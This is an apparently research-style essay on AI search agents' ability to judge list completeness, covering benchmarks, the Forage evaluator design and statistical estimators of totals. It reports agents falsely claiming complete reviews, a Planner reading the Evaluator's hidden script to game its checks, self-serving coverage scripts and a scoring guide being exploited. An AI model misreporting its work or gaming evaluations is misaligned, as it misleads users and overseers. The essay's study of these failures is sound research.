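The classes don't separate the errors perfectly, because a list that omits Neptune and includes Pluto counts as partially correct. Some of the 900 prompts have only one right answer, and the overall scores average these with the prompts that ask for lists. On a single-answer prompt, naming two candidates counts as a failure even if one is right.

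Three reviewers researched each prompt without seeing the proposed answer, and the team then compared their answers with it. If a reviewer's answer differed from the proposed one, the team corrected the key, rejected the reviewer's answer or removed the prompt as ambiguous. This is a stronger check than having one person compile the list, although reviewers using the same search engines could still miss the same obscure item.

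In the original results, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent came first, with an F1 of 81.9 percent, but it gave the exact answer on only 66.1 percent of prompts. On about 13.7 percent it found only part of the answer, and on 10.3 percent it found everything but added something wrong. The remaining 10 percent of its responses contained nothing correct.

Some of the failures again have little to do with the boundary. In one, the Gemini agent identified the right set of European countries but ranked them wrongly, because it estimated their freight tonnage when it couldn't find the figures. In another, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to contain all the data it needed, couldn't open it, and stopped. The Gemini agent found the same data, kept looking elsewhere and got part of the answer.

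For a third prompt, GPT-5 Pro had to list the botanists in a library's collection who had never held a particular professorship. It listed the botanists correctly but failed to remove those who had held the post. Gupta and colleagues call this a failure of the stopping criterion, but it looks more like a failure to apply an explicit condition in the prompt, since searching longer or stopping sooner would not have fixed it.

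### Why Claude Opus 4.5 scored 40 and then 80

Scores on *DeepSearchQA* rose quickly in 2026. Anthropic's system card reports an F1 of 93.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, with an exact answer on 84.8 percent of prompts. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, did slightly better. In the table below, the partially correct column is the remainder after subtracting the other three classes.

| System | Source | F1 | Fully correct | Partially correct | Complete but padded | Fully incorrect |
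|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | Gupta and colleagues | 81.9% | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gupta and colleagues | 40.2% | 24.0% | 21.2% | 4.2% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 88.7% | 77.3% | 10.2% | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 93.1% | 84.8% | 7.0% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 94.4% | 86.9% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 3.1% |

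The score may be levelling off. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports 94.2 percent for the June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5, marginally below Mythos Preview. Some of the few remaining failures could come from the answer key. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may go out of date if a source website changes or disappears.

Claude Opus 4.5's score in the table is oddly low, at less than half that of its immediate successor. A later listing, Wizwand's *Deep Search Question Answering on Deep SearchQA* (2026), gives it 80. Wizwand gathers results from elsewhere and may have mixed some up. Its score of 79 for GPT-5, for instance, matches what Gupta and colleagues found for the stronger GPT-5 Pro. But a score of around 80 for Opus 4.5 would fit much better with Anthropic's results for the next version.

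The most likely explanation, inferred from the scores, is that the two sets of testers ran the model differently. In the original test, half of Opus 4.5's responses contained no correct item. An agent that searches competently but stops too soon would usually find at least one, so the model more likely had poor search tools or none. For its own tests, Anthropic gave the models web search and a tool for opening pages, and let them call both from code. It also set them to their highest reasoning effort and let them process up to a million tokens, or fragments of text, per task.

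Other tests confirm that the setup can matter this much. Lan and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 in three harnesses with identical search tools, and the model's column F1 ranged from 21.6 to 42 percent. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026), a company that provides access to many developers' models, tested different search engines on *DeepSearchQA*, with searches capped at 1, 5 or 25. The best result was 77 percent accuracy, from Claude Opus 5. That is lower than both the F1 and the fully correct rate that Anthropic reports for the older Opus 4.8.

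Even Anthropic's own figures for the same model have changed. The tests in earlier system cards used a feature that condenses an agent's working notes when they get too long. Anthropic turned this feature off for the Opus 4.8 tests, and the scores it reports for older models fell slightly.

A model may score low on this kind of benchmark only because it had no way to look further, so a low score doesn't show that it can't tell when a list is complete. High scores are easier to interpret, because an agent rarely returns exactly the right list by accident. They show that by spring 2026 the best agents, with good tools and a generous budget, could usually tell where the list ended when the prompt stated a clear rule for what to include.

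### What these benchmarks leave out

Wong and colleagues motivate WideSearch with the example of a job seeker who wants every vacancy that matches their role, location and experience. The benchmark could not include that task, because vacancies change daily and the researchers required stable answers. Gupta and colleagues made a similar choice, and suggest that future versions of their benchmark could include live questions, such as the current membership of a parliamentary committee. If the list keeps changing, the agent must also decide when its earlier results are too old to trust.

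Both groups also removed ambiguity. Users' original queries were often vague, so the WideSearch annotators rewrote them until it was clear what belonged in the table. A real request for "all our competitors" doesn't specify whether to include a company that sells a similar product in another country. The agent would have to settle this before counting, and asking the user might be the best way. In WideSearch, some agents asked the user to narrow the question, and the researchers classed this as a type of failure.

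The prompts also specify much of the answer's format. WideSearch and DeepWideSearch both give the agent the table's columns. The concert prompt even requires a separate line for each show and forbids date ranges. Without those rules, an agent could list "three nights in Sydney" as one item while the grader counted three. Someone planning a market survey gets no such instructions and has to decide what counts as one item and which facts about it to record.

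These answer keys also give every item the same weight. Missing a large competitor lowers an agent's score as much as missing a tiny one, though the user would care far more about the large one. Gupta and colleagues propose giving core answers more weight than peripheral ones. They also score only the final list, so a lucky guess earns as much credit as a careful search. An agent that says its list may be incomplete gets the same score as one that returns the same list and claims it is complete.

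The hardest limitation to remove comes from the answer key. A benchmark can include a list only if people can complete it, and WideSearch also requires every item to be publicly available through ordinary search engines. This rules out lists whose items are scattered through private records and lists that nobody has finished. High recall on the remaining tasks is good evidence that an agent will do well on lists that a few careful people could compile in an afternoon. It is weaker evidence that the agent would do well at finding every protein linked to a disease, where the grader would have to estimate how many there are.

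## Do agents mistake what they found for everything there is?

Agents sometimes find only part of a list and report it as complete, but nobody has established how often this happens or why. Xie, who named the problem "denominator blindness", thinks it happens because the same agent does the work and judges it. The main evidence is one figure from an experiment whose details aren't public, and that figure may only show that the agent didn't search enough.

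### The agent that found 15.9 percent

Xie describes an agent that had to collect everything in an archive. It found 15.9 percent of the items, concluded that there were no others, and reported 100 percent coverage.

The figure comes from tests of Forage V1, the first version of Xie's system for open-world tasks. V1's report and code don't seem to be public, so the only accounts of the result are the report on Forage V2 and the project page. According to these, Xie tested V1 on an archive of government announcements and a collection of historical publications, and the full system reached 98.8 percent recall. They don't specify the model, the number of runs, the size of either collection or the source of the answer key. It's also unclear which collection produced the 15.9 percent.

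The figure is hard to interpret without these details. If the agent read one page of search results and stopped, even though the archive's index listed the total, it made a serious misjudgment. But if most of the items were on pages its tools couldn't open, a careful person with the same tools might have made the same mistake. And if the figure comes from a single run, it is weak evidence of how agents usually behave.

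Neither of the two other sources that Xie cites as confirmation measures this error. One is Anthropic's remark that agents "confidently praise mediocre work", which is about quality. The other is WideSearch, whose 5.1 percent figure is the share of tables that were perfect.

### How Forage separates the two jobs

In Forage, an agent called the Evaluator estimates how much there is to find, and another called the Planner works out how to collect it. They run on the same model but in separate conversations. Each round has four steps:

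1. The Evaluator looks for outside evidence of the total, such as a site map, a database's own count or an archive's index. It writes a script that calculates coverage, along with a shared description of the format and fields it expects.
2. The Planner receives the latest coverage figure, a report on the gaps and a summary of the available sources. It then writes a script that collects the items.
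3. The Executor, an ordinary program with no language model, runs the Planner's script and then the Evaluator's.
4. The Evaluator examines the results, revises its estimate if necessary and decides whether to start another round.

In one V2 run, the Evaluator estimated that there were 285 items, then raised this to 295 and finally to 303. Coverage dipped in the last round because the estimate had gone up, even though the Planner hadn't lost any items. An agent that only counts its own results would never see its coverage fall in this way.

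To decide whether to stop, the Evaluator checks the calculated coverage figure, then judges whether its estimate has settled, whether any sources remain unexplored and whether more work would add much. From the second round on, its prompt also includes questions about whether the estimate is still accurate and whether the Evaluator is being too lenient. If the Evaluator never decides to stop, the run ends when progress levels off or the budget runs out (eight rounds in V2).

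Neither agent may read the other's script. Xie worries that if the Evaluator knew which pages the Planner was using, it might look for missing items only on those pages, and that if the Planner knew the estimate was 110, it might stop at 110. The first concern is reasonable, but the system doesn't really address the second, because a Planner that has collected 88 items and learns that its coverage is 80 percent can work out that the estimate is 110.

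V2 adds a shared memory. After each run, both agents write down lessons about the task, and agents in later runs can read these notes and decide whether to follow them. During development, a Planner found the Evaluator's hidden script on a mathematics task and tailored its solution to the checks. The agents then recorded this form of cheating in their notes as a useful lesson, which contaminated later runs. Xie excluded the affected experiments from the results and gave each agent a separate workspace that the other cannot reach.

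### Counting graphics cards

In the main V2 experiment, agents had to list every desktop graphics card that NVIDIA released between 1990 and 2024, with nine facts about each. There is no agreed total, because people can disagree about what counts as a separate product. For example, a manufacturer may sell the same card with two kinds of memory, or a computer maker may resell it under another name.

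Xie ran the task six times in each of three conditions. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6, the stronger model, started without notes and built them up from run to run. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked without notes, and in the third it worked with the notes from Opus.

| Condition | Final estimates of the total | Mean coverage | Mean rounds | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, building up notes | 265–303 | 99.7% | 4.0 | $5.05 |
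| Sonnet, unaided | 320–411 | 93.1% | 7.0 | $9.40 |
| Sonnet, with Opus's notes | 266–359 | 98.6% | 4.5 | $5.13 |

The notes seem to have saved Sonnet a lot of work. They included a warning that TechPowerUp, a large database of graphics cards, blocks automated visitors, and advice to write a list of known cards directly into the collection script instead of extracting them from Wikipedia's inconsistent tables. Without this advice, Sonnet spent several rounds repairing badly read tables, and one run accumulated 3,743 records, many of them duplicates.

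The coverage figures are much weaker evidence, because each run measures coverage against its own final estimate. In the first Opus run, the agents found 285 cards, estimated that there were 285 and reported 100 percent coverage. In the second, they found 297 out of an estimated 303 and reported 98 percent. The second run had the lowest coverage of the six but collected the most cards. In the last run, the agents reported 100 percent after finding only 265 cards, which is 87 percent of the second run's estimate.

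That doesn't make the second run better, since its larger total may include cards that shouldn't count separately. Xie acknowledges that the percentages aren't comparable between runs and treats the spread in the estimates as a measure of how ambiguous "product" is. Some of the spread probably does come from that ambiguity, but runs can also differ because one missed cards. Comparing the lists card by card would help separate the two causes. If the second run's extra cards were all resold versions of cards on the other lists, the runs differed only in how they defined "product", but if the extras included distinct models, the other runs missed them.

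The six Opus runs also don't show that notes improved coverage or speed. The first run, which had no notes, and the last, which started with 46, both took four rounds and reported 100 percent. The final estimates did become steadier across the six runs: 285, 303, 274, 269, 273 and 265. Opus may have come to understand the product range better, or it may have reused definitions from earlier runs.

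Unaided Sonnet's estimates were all higher than any of Opus's, which Xie attributes to duplicates that Sonnet failed to remove. Nobody knows the true total, so Sonnet's estimates are too high only relative to Opus's, but they show that a separate Evaluator can err upward as well as downward. Separating the roles is therefore not enough to produce a reliable total, though this doesn't refute denominator blindness, which Xie defines as a fault of agents that judge themselves. An agent whose estimate is too low stops early, while one whose estimate is too high keeps looking for cards that don't exist, which may partly explain why unaided Sonnet took seven rounds.

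The Evaluator was clearly useful in one unaided Sonnet run. The coverage script reported 89 percent, but the Evaluator noticed that 88.1 percent of the records had a date instead of a product name, and it put the true coverage at 33.9 percent. The error was in the count of valid records, not in the total, and a simple check for dates in the name column would also have caught it.

A separate Evaluator can also miss the same things as the Planner. Both agents in a run use the same model, and with TechPowerUp blocked, both relied heavily on Wikipedia. One agent wrote in its notes that Wikipedia covers about 95 percent of the consumer desktop cards in TechPowerUp, but it couldn't open TechPowerUp, and Xie doesn't explain where the figure came from. If Wikipedia omits a card and the model doesn't remember it, neither agent is likely to notice. For the same reason, capture–recapture, which estimates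 a total from the overlap between two searches, would tend to underestimate the number of cards.

### Three runs that agreed on 266

The last three Sonnet runs with notes all estimated 266 cards. Xie calls this the strongest evidence that notes help an agent judge how much there is to find, and describes the runs as independent because each began a new session.

The runs shared notes, so they were not independent, and their agreement on 266 is only weak evidence that the number is right. By the last run, the notes contained the number. One entry reads "The 266 convergence point is stable across runs", and the Evaluator in the sixth run cited the earlier runs' agreement as a reason to accept 266.

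Xie's main argument against this interpretation is that 266 falls within Opus's range of 265 to 303. But Sonnet's notes came from Opus, so Sonnet would probably get a total in that range whether it had learned to count the cards properly or had just copied Opus's idea of the total. Xie also points out that the three runs started from different lists, two of which had 254 and 267 cards. This shows that they didn't all follow the same steps, although agents can take different steps towards a number they already expect. Xie concedes that the data can't rule this out.

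An experiment could separate the two explanations fairly easily. *When Context Hurts* (2026), a study of passing notes between teams of agents, is a good model. It ran 20 independent trials in each condition, and the conditions included no notes and an irrelevant document. For the graphics cards, one group of agents could receive the notes with every total removed, and another could receive notes with a false total of 240. Each run would start from its group's original notes, without additions from other runs. If the second group ended up near 240, the agents were copying the number. If both groups ended up near 266, the agents had probably learned a consistent way to count from the notes.

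### Proteins and proofs

In another V2 task, Opus had to collect all proteins directly associated with type 2 diabetes in humans. In practice, it collected reviewed entries from UniProt, a large protein database. The first five runs each estimated a total of 28, and the sixth estimated 30.

Xie considers this task close to closed-world because a database query almost supplies the total. That total would count the proteins that UniProt links to the disease, which may be fewer than are actually involved. Xie doesn't explain the two extra proteins. If the experiment had ended after five runs, the total of 28 would have looked settled.

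The sixth run's coverage was 99.9 percent. Counting whole proteins out of 30 can't produce that figure, so the script must also have given credit for the details recorded about each protein. The Evaluator had to decide how to treat missing details. For example, six proteins had no entry for biological pathways. The Evaluator checked the source, found that the information wasn't there, and noted that such cases shouldn't count as failures. Otherwise, the Planner might have kept searching for information it could never find.

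The third task came from First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics questions published with the answers withheld. Question 10 asks for an efficient way to solve a very large system of equations that arises when filling in the missing entries of a many-dimensional table of numbers. There is no list of items to collect, so the denominator is the number of checks the Evaluator invents.

The Evaluator chose seven or eight checks for each of the six Opus runs. A score of 100 percent meant the solution had passed them all, but Xie didn't compare the solutions with the question author's answer. If the Evaluator left out a check for an important step, a solution could miss that step and still score 100 percent.

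The number of checks is also a poor guide to how thorough they were. The first and sixth runs each had seven checks, but those in the sixth were a much harder test. The first run's checks mostly looked for particular words and symbols. The score stuck at 83.2 percent, and the Evaluator stopped because it judged that the checks were at fault. The sixth run's checks contained 31 smaller ones and tested the solution's numerical accuracy by running its code.

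On another First Proof question, about graphs, the Evaluators found real mathematical errors. One noticed that a solution had applied an inequality in the wrong direction, and another disproved a proposed construction by testing it on a small graph. These findings are better evidence for having a separate judge than the coverage scores are, but they don't show that the Evaluators thought of everything worth checking.

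### Does the fault lie in the judge or the search?

Xie argues that denominator blindness is structural, so better prompts and stronger models won't fix it. According to the Forage project page, an agent judging its own work also has an incentive to declare the work finished too early. Xie compares the Evaluator to a financial auditor, since even a very competent accountant shouldn't audit their own firm.

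But Xie also writes that the agent behind the 15.9 percent "never searched broadly enough" to discover how much there was. An agent that searches too narrowly can misjudge the total even when self-interest plays no part.

The comparison between the single agent and Forage V1 can't separate these explanations, because Forage changes several things at once. It adds a second agent, repeated rounds, and an instruction for the Evaluator to look for outside evidence of the total, and it very likely uses more computing power. Any of these could have raised recall. V2 can't separate the explanations either, because every condition used both agents.

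The closest thing to a direct test is a V1 experiment in which the Planner wrote the script that scored its own work. According to Xie, coverage was always at least 100 percent. As an example of such self-serving scoring, Xie describes a script that divides by the estimated total or the number collected, whichever is larger.

Suppose an agent using this rule expects 254 cards and finds 299. Ordinary coverage would be 299/254, or 118 percent, which shows that the estimate was too low. The script instead divides 299 by 299 and reports 100 percent, which hides the error. If the agent finds only 200 cards, the script divides by 254 and reports 79 percent. The score is perfect only when the agent finds at least as many cards as it expected. The lower the estimate, the more misleading a perfect score is, and a wider search would probably have raised the estimate.

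DeepSearchQA scores have also risen rapidly, apparently without a separate evaluator, which is hard to explain if better models and tools make no difference. There could still be a structural problem on tasks with vaguer prompts.

*AI Scientists Are Only as Good as Their Evidence* (2026) supports the search explanation more directly. It studies agents that assess the value of experimental drugs, a task that requires knowing which competing drugs exist. Each report's score combined the quality of its verdict with its coverage of a reference list of competitors. Agents with access to proprietary data scored 7.43, compared with 2.57 for agents given only extra reasoning skills, which included criticizing their own conclusions. The measure favors agents with more data because it includes coverage, but the result suggests that self-criticism is a poor substitute for access to the right sources.

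In the same study, a separate judge that read only the written report could assess whether the verdict was sound, but it couldn't identify which competitors were missing. An independent Evaluator helps find omissions only if it looks beyond the work it is judging, as Forage's does.

### False claims when the total is known

An agent can also report 100 percent when it knows the total, or could easily look it up. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with OverclaimBench, in which the agent must review a set of files already in its workspace. The tasks included auditing a billing service's code and checking a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files for each task fit within the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

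The researchers ran 12 models a total of 1,140 times and used the agents' logs to check which files they had opened. They counted a file if the agent had seen even one distinctive line from it. Even by this generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of these incomplete runs, the final response was misleading. Most of the misleading responses explicitly claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the missed files.

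Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4 percent. The researchers designed the tasks to make thorough reviewing difficult, so these rates probably don't apply to ordinary work.

Denominator blindness doesn't explain these results well. An agent can count the files in a folder with one command, and the researchers checked its claims against its own record of what it had read. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) reports the same kind of error in 10 of 47 code audits, which listed files or groups of files as analyzed when the agent had never opened or searched them. One report gave the correct total of 34 files but listed all of them as analyzed, although the agent had skipped the lowest-priority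 ones.

Suppose an agent must inspect all 300 bridges in a county. If it finds only 100 on its map, inspects them all and reports 100 percent, it has the wrong total. If it knows about all 300, inspects 100 and still reports 100 percent, it has made a false claim about its work. A wider search would help in the first case, but in the second the agent needs to report accurately what it did.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether dividing the work made agents more honest. In 1,200 additional runs with six models, they either required the main agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents or prohibited it. Delegation increased the share of runs in which the agents opened every file. But when delegated reviews were incomplete, the agents still did not disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of final responses, depending on the model.

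This counts against Xie less than it first seems to. The agent making the claim had handed much of the reading to others, but it was still responsible for the whole review, and nobody independent checked it. The experiment shows that dividing the labor isn't enough to make reports accurate, but it didn't test whether a separate judge would help.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish. If the grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits to skipping files may score worse than one that claims to have read everything. This could explain the incentive to declare victory that Xie proposes, but Smyth and colleagues didn't test it. It also implies a different remedy, which is to reward accurate reports in training, even if the same agent does the work and writes the report.

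### Evaluators that change along with the agent

Forage is one of several recent systems in which the evaluation method changes during the work. One reason is that an agent may run out of ways to improve against a fixed test. A research group at Cambridge reports in *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) that a long search by agents stalled while the evaluation procedure stayed the same. However, changing the test risks making it easier to pass without making it more accurate.

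*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this danger. Its system, Double Ratchet, improves an agent's skills and the metric that scores them at the same time. It builds the metric from small programs that each detect one kind of flaw, and selects combinations that agree with ten reference examples. It then checks the metric against other examples not used in the selection.

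Zhang and colleagues tested the system on programming, database queries and report writing. The agent's skills improved 88 to 110 percent as much with the evolving metric as they did when it learned from the correct answers or the best available scoring guide. When the researchers removed the safeguards based on the reference examples, the metric collapsed and detected nothing useful. In report writing, the agent also learned skills that exploited the scoring guide until an independent judge noticed.

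The independent judge's success supports Xie's case for separation. But the collapse suggests that an evolving evaluator also needs some reference points that it can't redefine. Forage's Evaluator is supposed to rely on outside sources for this, but it chooses and interprets them itself. A person could add a stronger check by taking ten graphics cards from TechPowerUp, a site the agents couldn't open, and counting how many appear in the final list. If three were missing, a claim of 100 percent coverage would be hard to defend.

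*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer in structure to Forage. One agent carries out a task, and an Evaluator inspects the results with tools, for example by reading the cells of a spreadsheet. The instructions for both can change between attempts. On 600 business tasks from AutomationBench, the full system passed 37.0 percent. It passed 34.3 percent without the active inspections and 35.4 percent when the Evaluator's instructions couldn't change.

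The comparison suggests that an Evaluator works better when it actively looks for evidence, though the differences are small and the experiment was repeated only three times. It doesn't show whether having a separate Evaluator helps, because all three versions had one. The task requirements also stayed fixed, so the Evaluator had to learn how to check them but not discover what they were. HGM, a different self-improvement method, had a pass rate of 31.8 percent without the benchmark's real scores and 42.6 percent with them, which shows how much a reliable outside signal can help.

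Some agents improve even when they judge their own changes. In *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent revises its own tools and instructions and decides which revisions to keep, while a separate test determines whether it has solved the task. Allowing these revisions raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 79.07 to 82.08 percent. This result is only loosely relevant to denominator blindness, because the tests already define what counts as finished.

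Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of Forage. The closest design may be in *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026), where new agents can improve only through a shared store of notes. The researchers set out to test whether such notes also help with unfamiliar tasks and with models from other families. Similar experiments could test Xie's claims about memory, but they would need to include an agent working alone to test denominator blindness.

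### An experiment to separate the explanations

A fairly cheap experiment could show whether the fault comes from combining the roles or from searching too little. It would need a long list with a reliable answer key, such as the 533 Taylor Swift concerts in WideSearch. One agent would collect concerts until it decided to stop. The researchers would then save its results and ask for an estimate of the total under four conditions.

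In two conditions, the agent that did the work would make the estimate. In the other two, a fresh agent on the same model would make it after reading the first agent's log and results. Within each pair, one agent could use only the existing material, and the other could search further, with the same budget in both cases. The table gives invented results for an agent that stopped after finding 200 concerts.

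| Who estimates the total | If combining the roles is the fault | If limited search is the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent, no further search | 200 | 200 |
| Fresh agent, no further search | 400 | 200 |
| Same agent, further search | 200 | 500 |
| Fresh agent, further search | 500 | 500 |

If Xie is right, a fresh agent should often notice from the same log that the first agent overlooked whole tours, and giving the original agent more searches should make little difference. If the problem is limited search, both agents should do well only if they can search further. The results could easily fall between these two patterns, so the researchers would need more than six runs per condition and several lists.

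They should also compare each agent's estimate with what it tells the user. An agent that privately estimates 500 concerts but presents the 200 it found as a complete list has the problem that Smyth and colleagues measured, not denominator blindness. Further searching wouldn't necessarily make its report more honest.

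## How can completeness be estimated when nobody has the full list?

An evaluator can estimate the length of the full list from how often separate searches find the same items. Heavy overlap suggests that little is left to find. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The method works well if the searches miss items for unrelated reasons, but AI agents often rely on the same model, search engine or website, so they can miss the same items. The estimated total then tends to be too low, which makes the work look more complete than it is.

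### Two searches and their overlap

Capture–recapture estimates a total from two samples. A column published by USENIX, a computing association, explains the method with frogs in a pond. A researcher catches some frogs, marks and releases them, then catches a second batch and counts the marked ones. For an agent's work, two separate searches replace the two catches.

Suppose search A finds 120 items and search B finds 100, with 60 in common. Search A found 60 of B's 100 items, or 60 percent. If B's items are a fair sample of everything that exists, A also found about 60 percent of everything, so the total is about 120/0.60:

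estimated total = (A's items × B's items) / items in both = 120 × 100 / 60 = 200

Suppose one search finds 120 items, another finds 100, and 60 items appear in both. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 120 × 100 / 60 = 200. Together the searches found 120 + 100 − 60 = 160 distinct items, so the estimated coverage is 160/200, or 80 percent. Chapman's version corrects for small counts by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result, which gives about 199 here.

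The formula assumes that finding an item in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. It also assumes that both lists contain only correct items and that items can be matched reliably between the lists. Each kind of violation biases the estimate in a particular direction.

| Problem | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Both searches use the same source | Too low |
| Some items are easy for both searches and others are hard for both | Too low |
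| The searches cover deliberately different ground | Too high |
| The evaluator fails to match two records of the same item | Too high |
| The evaluator matches records of two different items | Too low |
| One list contains wrong items | Too high |

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports an estimate of the total number of citations that was probably too high. Two programs extracted citations from the same material, one by label and the other by name. Only 21.4 percent of the citations found by label were also found by name, which implied that the programs had found about a third of all citations or less. But an author who cites something by label has no need to cite it by name as well, so the overlap could be small even if the programs had missed few citations.

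The same work shows how wrong items inflate the estimated total. If one list is complete and correct and the other has a precision of 0.80, the formula overstates the total by 25 percent (1/0.80 = 1.25).

Both samples also have to come from the world, not from the list being tested, as *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) points out. An agent that reads its earlier notes before searching again will mostly find the same items, and the overlap will reflect the notes.

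### When both searches miss the same items

Now suppose that 400 items exist, but both searches rely on one index that holds only 200 of them. The searches can still find 120 and 100 items with 60 in common, so the formula again estimates a total of 200 and a coverage of 80 percent. True coverage is 160/400, or 40 percent.

More searches of the same index make the error harder to notice. Once the searches have found all 200 items in the index, estimated coverage reaches 100 percent while true coverage is 50 percent. Forage's two agents ran this risk when they counted graphics cards, because both relied on Wikipedia.

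Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured a failure of this kind. The test replayed recorded sessions of AI agents, and each run included a 15-to-45-second shutdown of the two components that forward log records. A separate ledger counted every action, giving a true total of 316 to 353 per run. Two of the logs lost records in the same outage, so their overlap revealed little about what both had missed. Estimates from those two logs were too low by 54 actions on average. Their 95 percent intervals, which should contain the true total in about 95 percent of runs, contained it in only 10 of 277.

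Theodoro also compared the combined logs with a record of the final state, which consists of the data and outgoing messages left by the agents' actions. This record also misses actions, but for a different reason, since later actions can overwrite the effects of earlier ones. With the same formula, the interval contained the true number in 250 of the 277 runs. A wider interval, which allows for losses that come in bunches, contained it in 269. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. Even if all 23 count as failures, the wider interval contained the true number about 90 percent of the time.

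Two web searches would be a poor pair of sources for the county's bridge closures. The road department's notices and a bus company's record of diversions would be better, because buses would still take another route if a clerk forgot to publish a notice.

An estimate may be wrong without showing any sign of it. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose actions a fifth more often when the final-state record couldn't show them. The interval then contained the true number only 19 percent of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. Theodoro therefore concludes that evaluators have to check the assumptions by examining how a system produces its records.

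With a third list, an evaluator can check whether pairs of lists overlap more than independent lists would, but the estimate of how many items are missing from all three still depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

An evaluator can at least show how much the estimate depends on assuming that the searches are independent. The odds ratio measures how strongly success in one search goes with success in the other, and it equals 1 when the searches are independent. In the example, a ratio of 1 implies 40 unseen items. A ratio of 2 implies 80, which raises the total to 240 and lowers coverage to 67 percent. The shared index corresponds to a ratio of 6, which gives 240 unseen items and the correct total of 400. When Theodoro allowed for ratios between 1 and 1.5, the interval contained the true number in 271 of the 277 runs. An evaluator can't determine the right ratio from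 the two lists, but reporting a range of 200 to 240 is more honest than reporting only 200.

### What items seen only once reveal

Another approach counts how often each item appears in one long series of observations. If an agent has seen nearly every item several times, it has probably found most of what its method can find. If it has seen many items only once, it has probably missed others by chance.

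Alan Turing turned this into a formula while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If *n* is the number of observations and *f*1 is the number of items seen exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next observation is a new item ≈ *f*1 / *n*

According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for the formula, but Good later forgot the details. One way to see why it works is to remove one observation at random. The removed observation is new relative to the rest only if its item was seen just once, which is true of *f*1 of the *n* observations. For example, if an agent extracts 200 company names from search results, counting repeats, and 10 companies appear only once, the chance that the next name is new is about 5 percent.

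The estimate needs a lot of data to be reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formal guarantee for independent observations from an unchanging source. With 1,000 observations, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the true chance at least 95 percent of the time, and with 10,000 it is within about 5. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller.

Many items can be missing even when the chance of finding something new is low. Suppose an industry has 50 large companies, which account for 99 percent of search results, and 1,000 tiny ones, which share the remaining 1 percent. After 1,000 results, an agent will have seen all the large companies and about 10 tiny ones, most of them once. The formula correctly gives a 1 percent chance that the next result is new, but the agent has found only about 60 of the 1,050 companies, or 6 percent.

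In software testing, the chance of finding something new is useful in itself. Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, and *STADS* (2018) treats each new path through the program as a new species. In one example, the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 8 in ten million after a day. This estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a new vulnerability, which *STADS* calls residual risk. The limit applies to a single input. At the later rate, ten million more inputs could reveal as many as eight new paths, and an attacker might well run that many.

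### Estimating a minimum total

Chao1 estimates the total itself. It uses *f*1 along with *f*2, the number of items seen exactly twice:

estimated minimum total = items seen + *f*1² / (2 × *f*2)

If an agent has seen 90 items, 30 of them once and 15 twice, the formula gives 90 + 900/30 = 120. The agent has therefore found at most about 75 percent of what exists.

The formula comes from a simple model in which each of *N* items turns up at random, λ times on average. The Poisson distribution then gives the expected number of items for each count:

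- seen zero times: *N*e^−λ
- seen once: *N*λe^−λ
- seen twice: *N*λ²e^−λ / 2

Chao1 squares the number of items seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If all items are equally likely to be seen, this gives *N*e^−λ, the number never seen, where *N* is the total number of items and λ is the average number of times each is seen. If some items are rarer than others, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the result is too small, so Chao1 estimates a minimum. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses it this way for a catalogue of medieval chants and reports the largest share of each genre that cataloguers could already have seen.

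A minimum can be correct but too low to be useful. In the industry with 1,000 tiny companies, *f*1 is about 10 and *f*2 is probably zero. When *f*2 is zero, a common variant replaces the added term with *f*1(*f*1 − 1)/2, which gives 60 + 45 = 105 companies, a tenth of the real number.

Bad matching can also push the estimate above the true total. Suppose the agent in the earlier example mistakes two spellings of the same item for different items in five of the 15 cases where it saw an item twice. Those five items become ten items seen once. The agent now appears to have seen 95 items, with *f*1 = 40 and *f*2 = 10, and the estimate rises from 120 to 95 + 1,600/20 = 175. Statisticians have devised many alternatives to Chao1, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) tests 12 formulas of this kind, but none of them can correct a list that counts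 the same item twice.

### Lists collected from a crowd

*Getting It All from the Crowd* (Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues, 2012) tried these methods on a problem very close to an open-world task, using a database that could pay people online to supply missing records. In such a database, a request for "all ice cream flavors" has no natural end, because another worker might always know one more. The researchers paid workers one cent per answer to name US states, UN members or ice cream flavors, and collected more than 25,000 answers across these and other lists.

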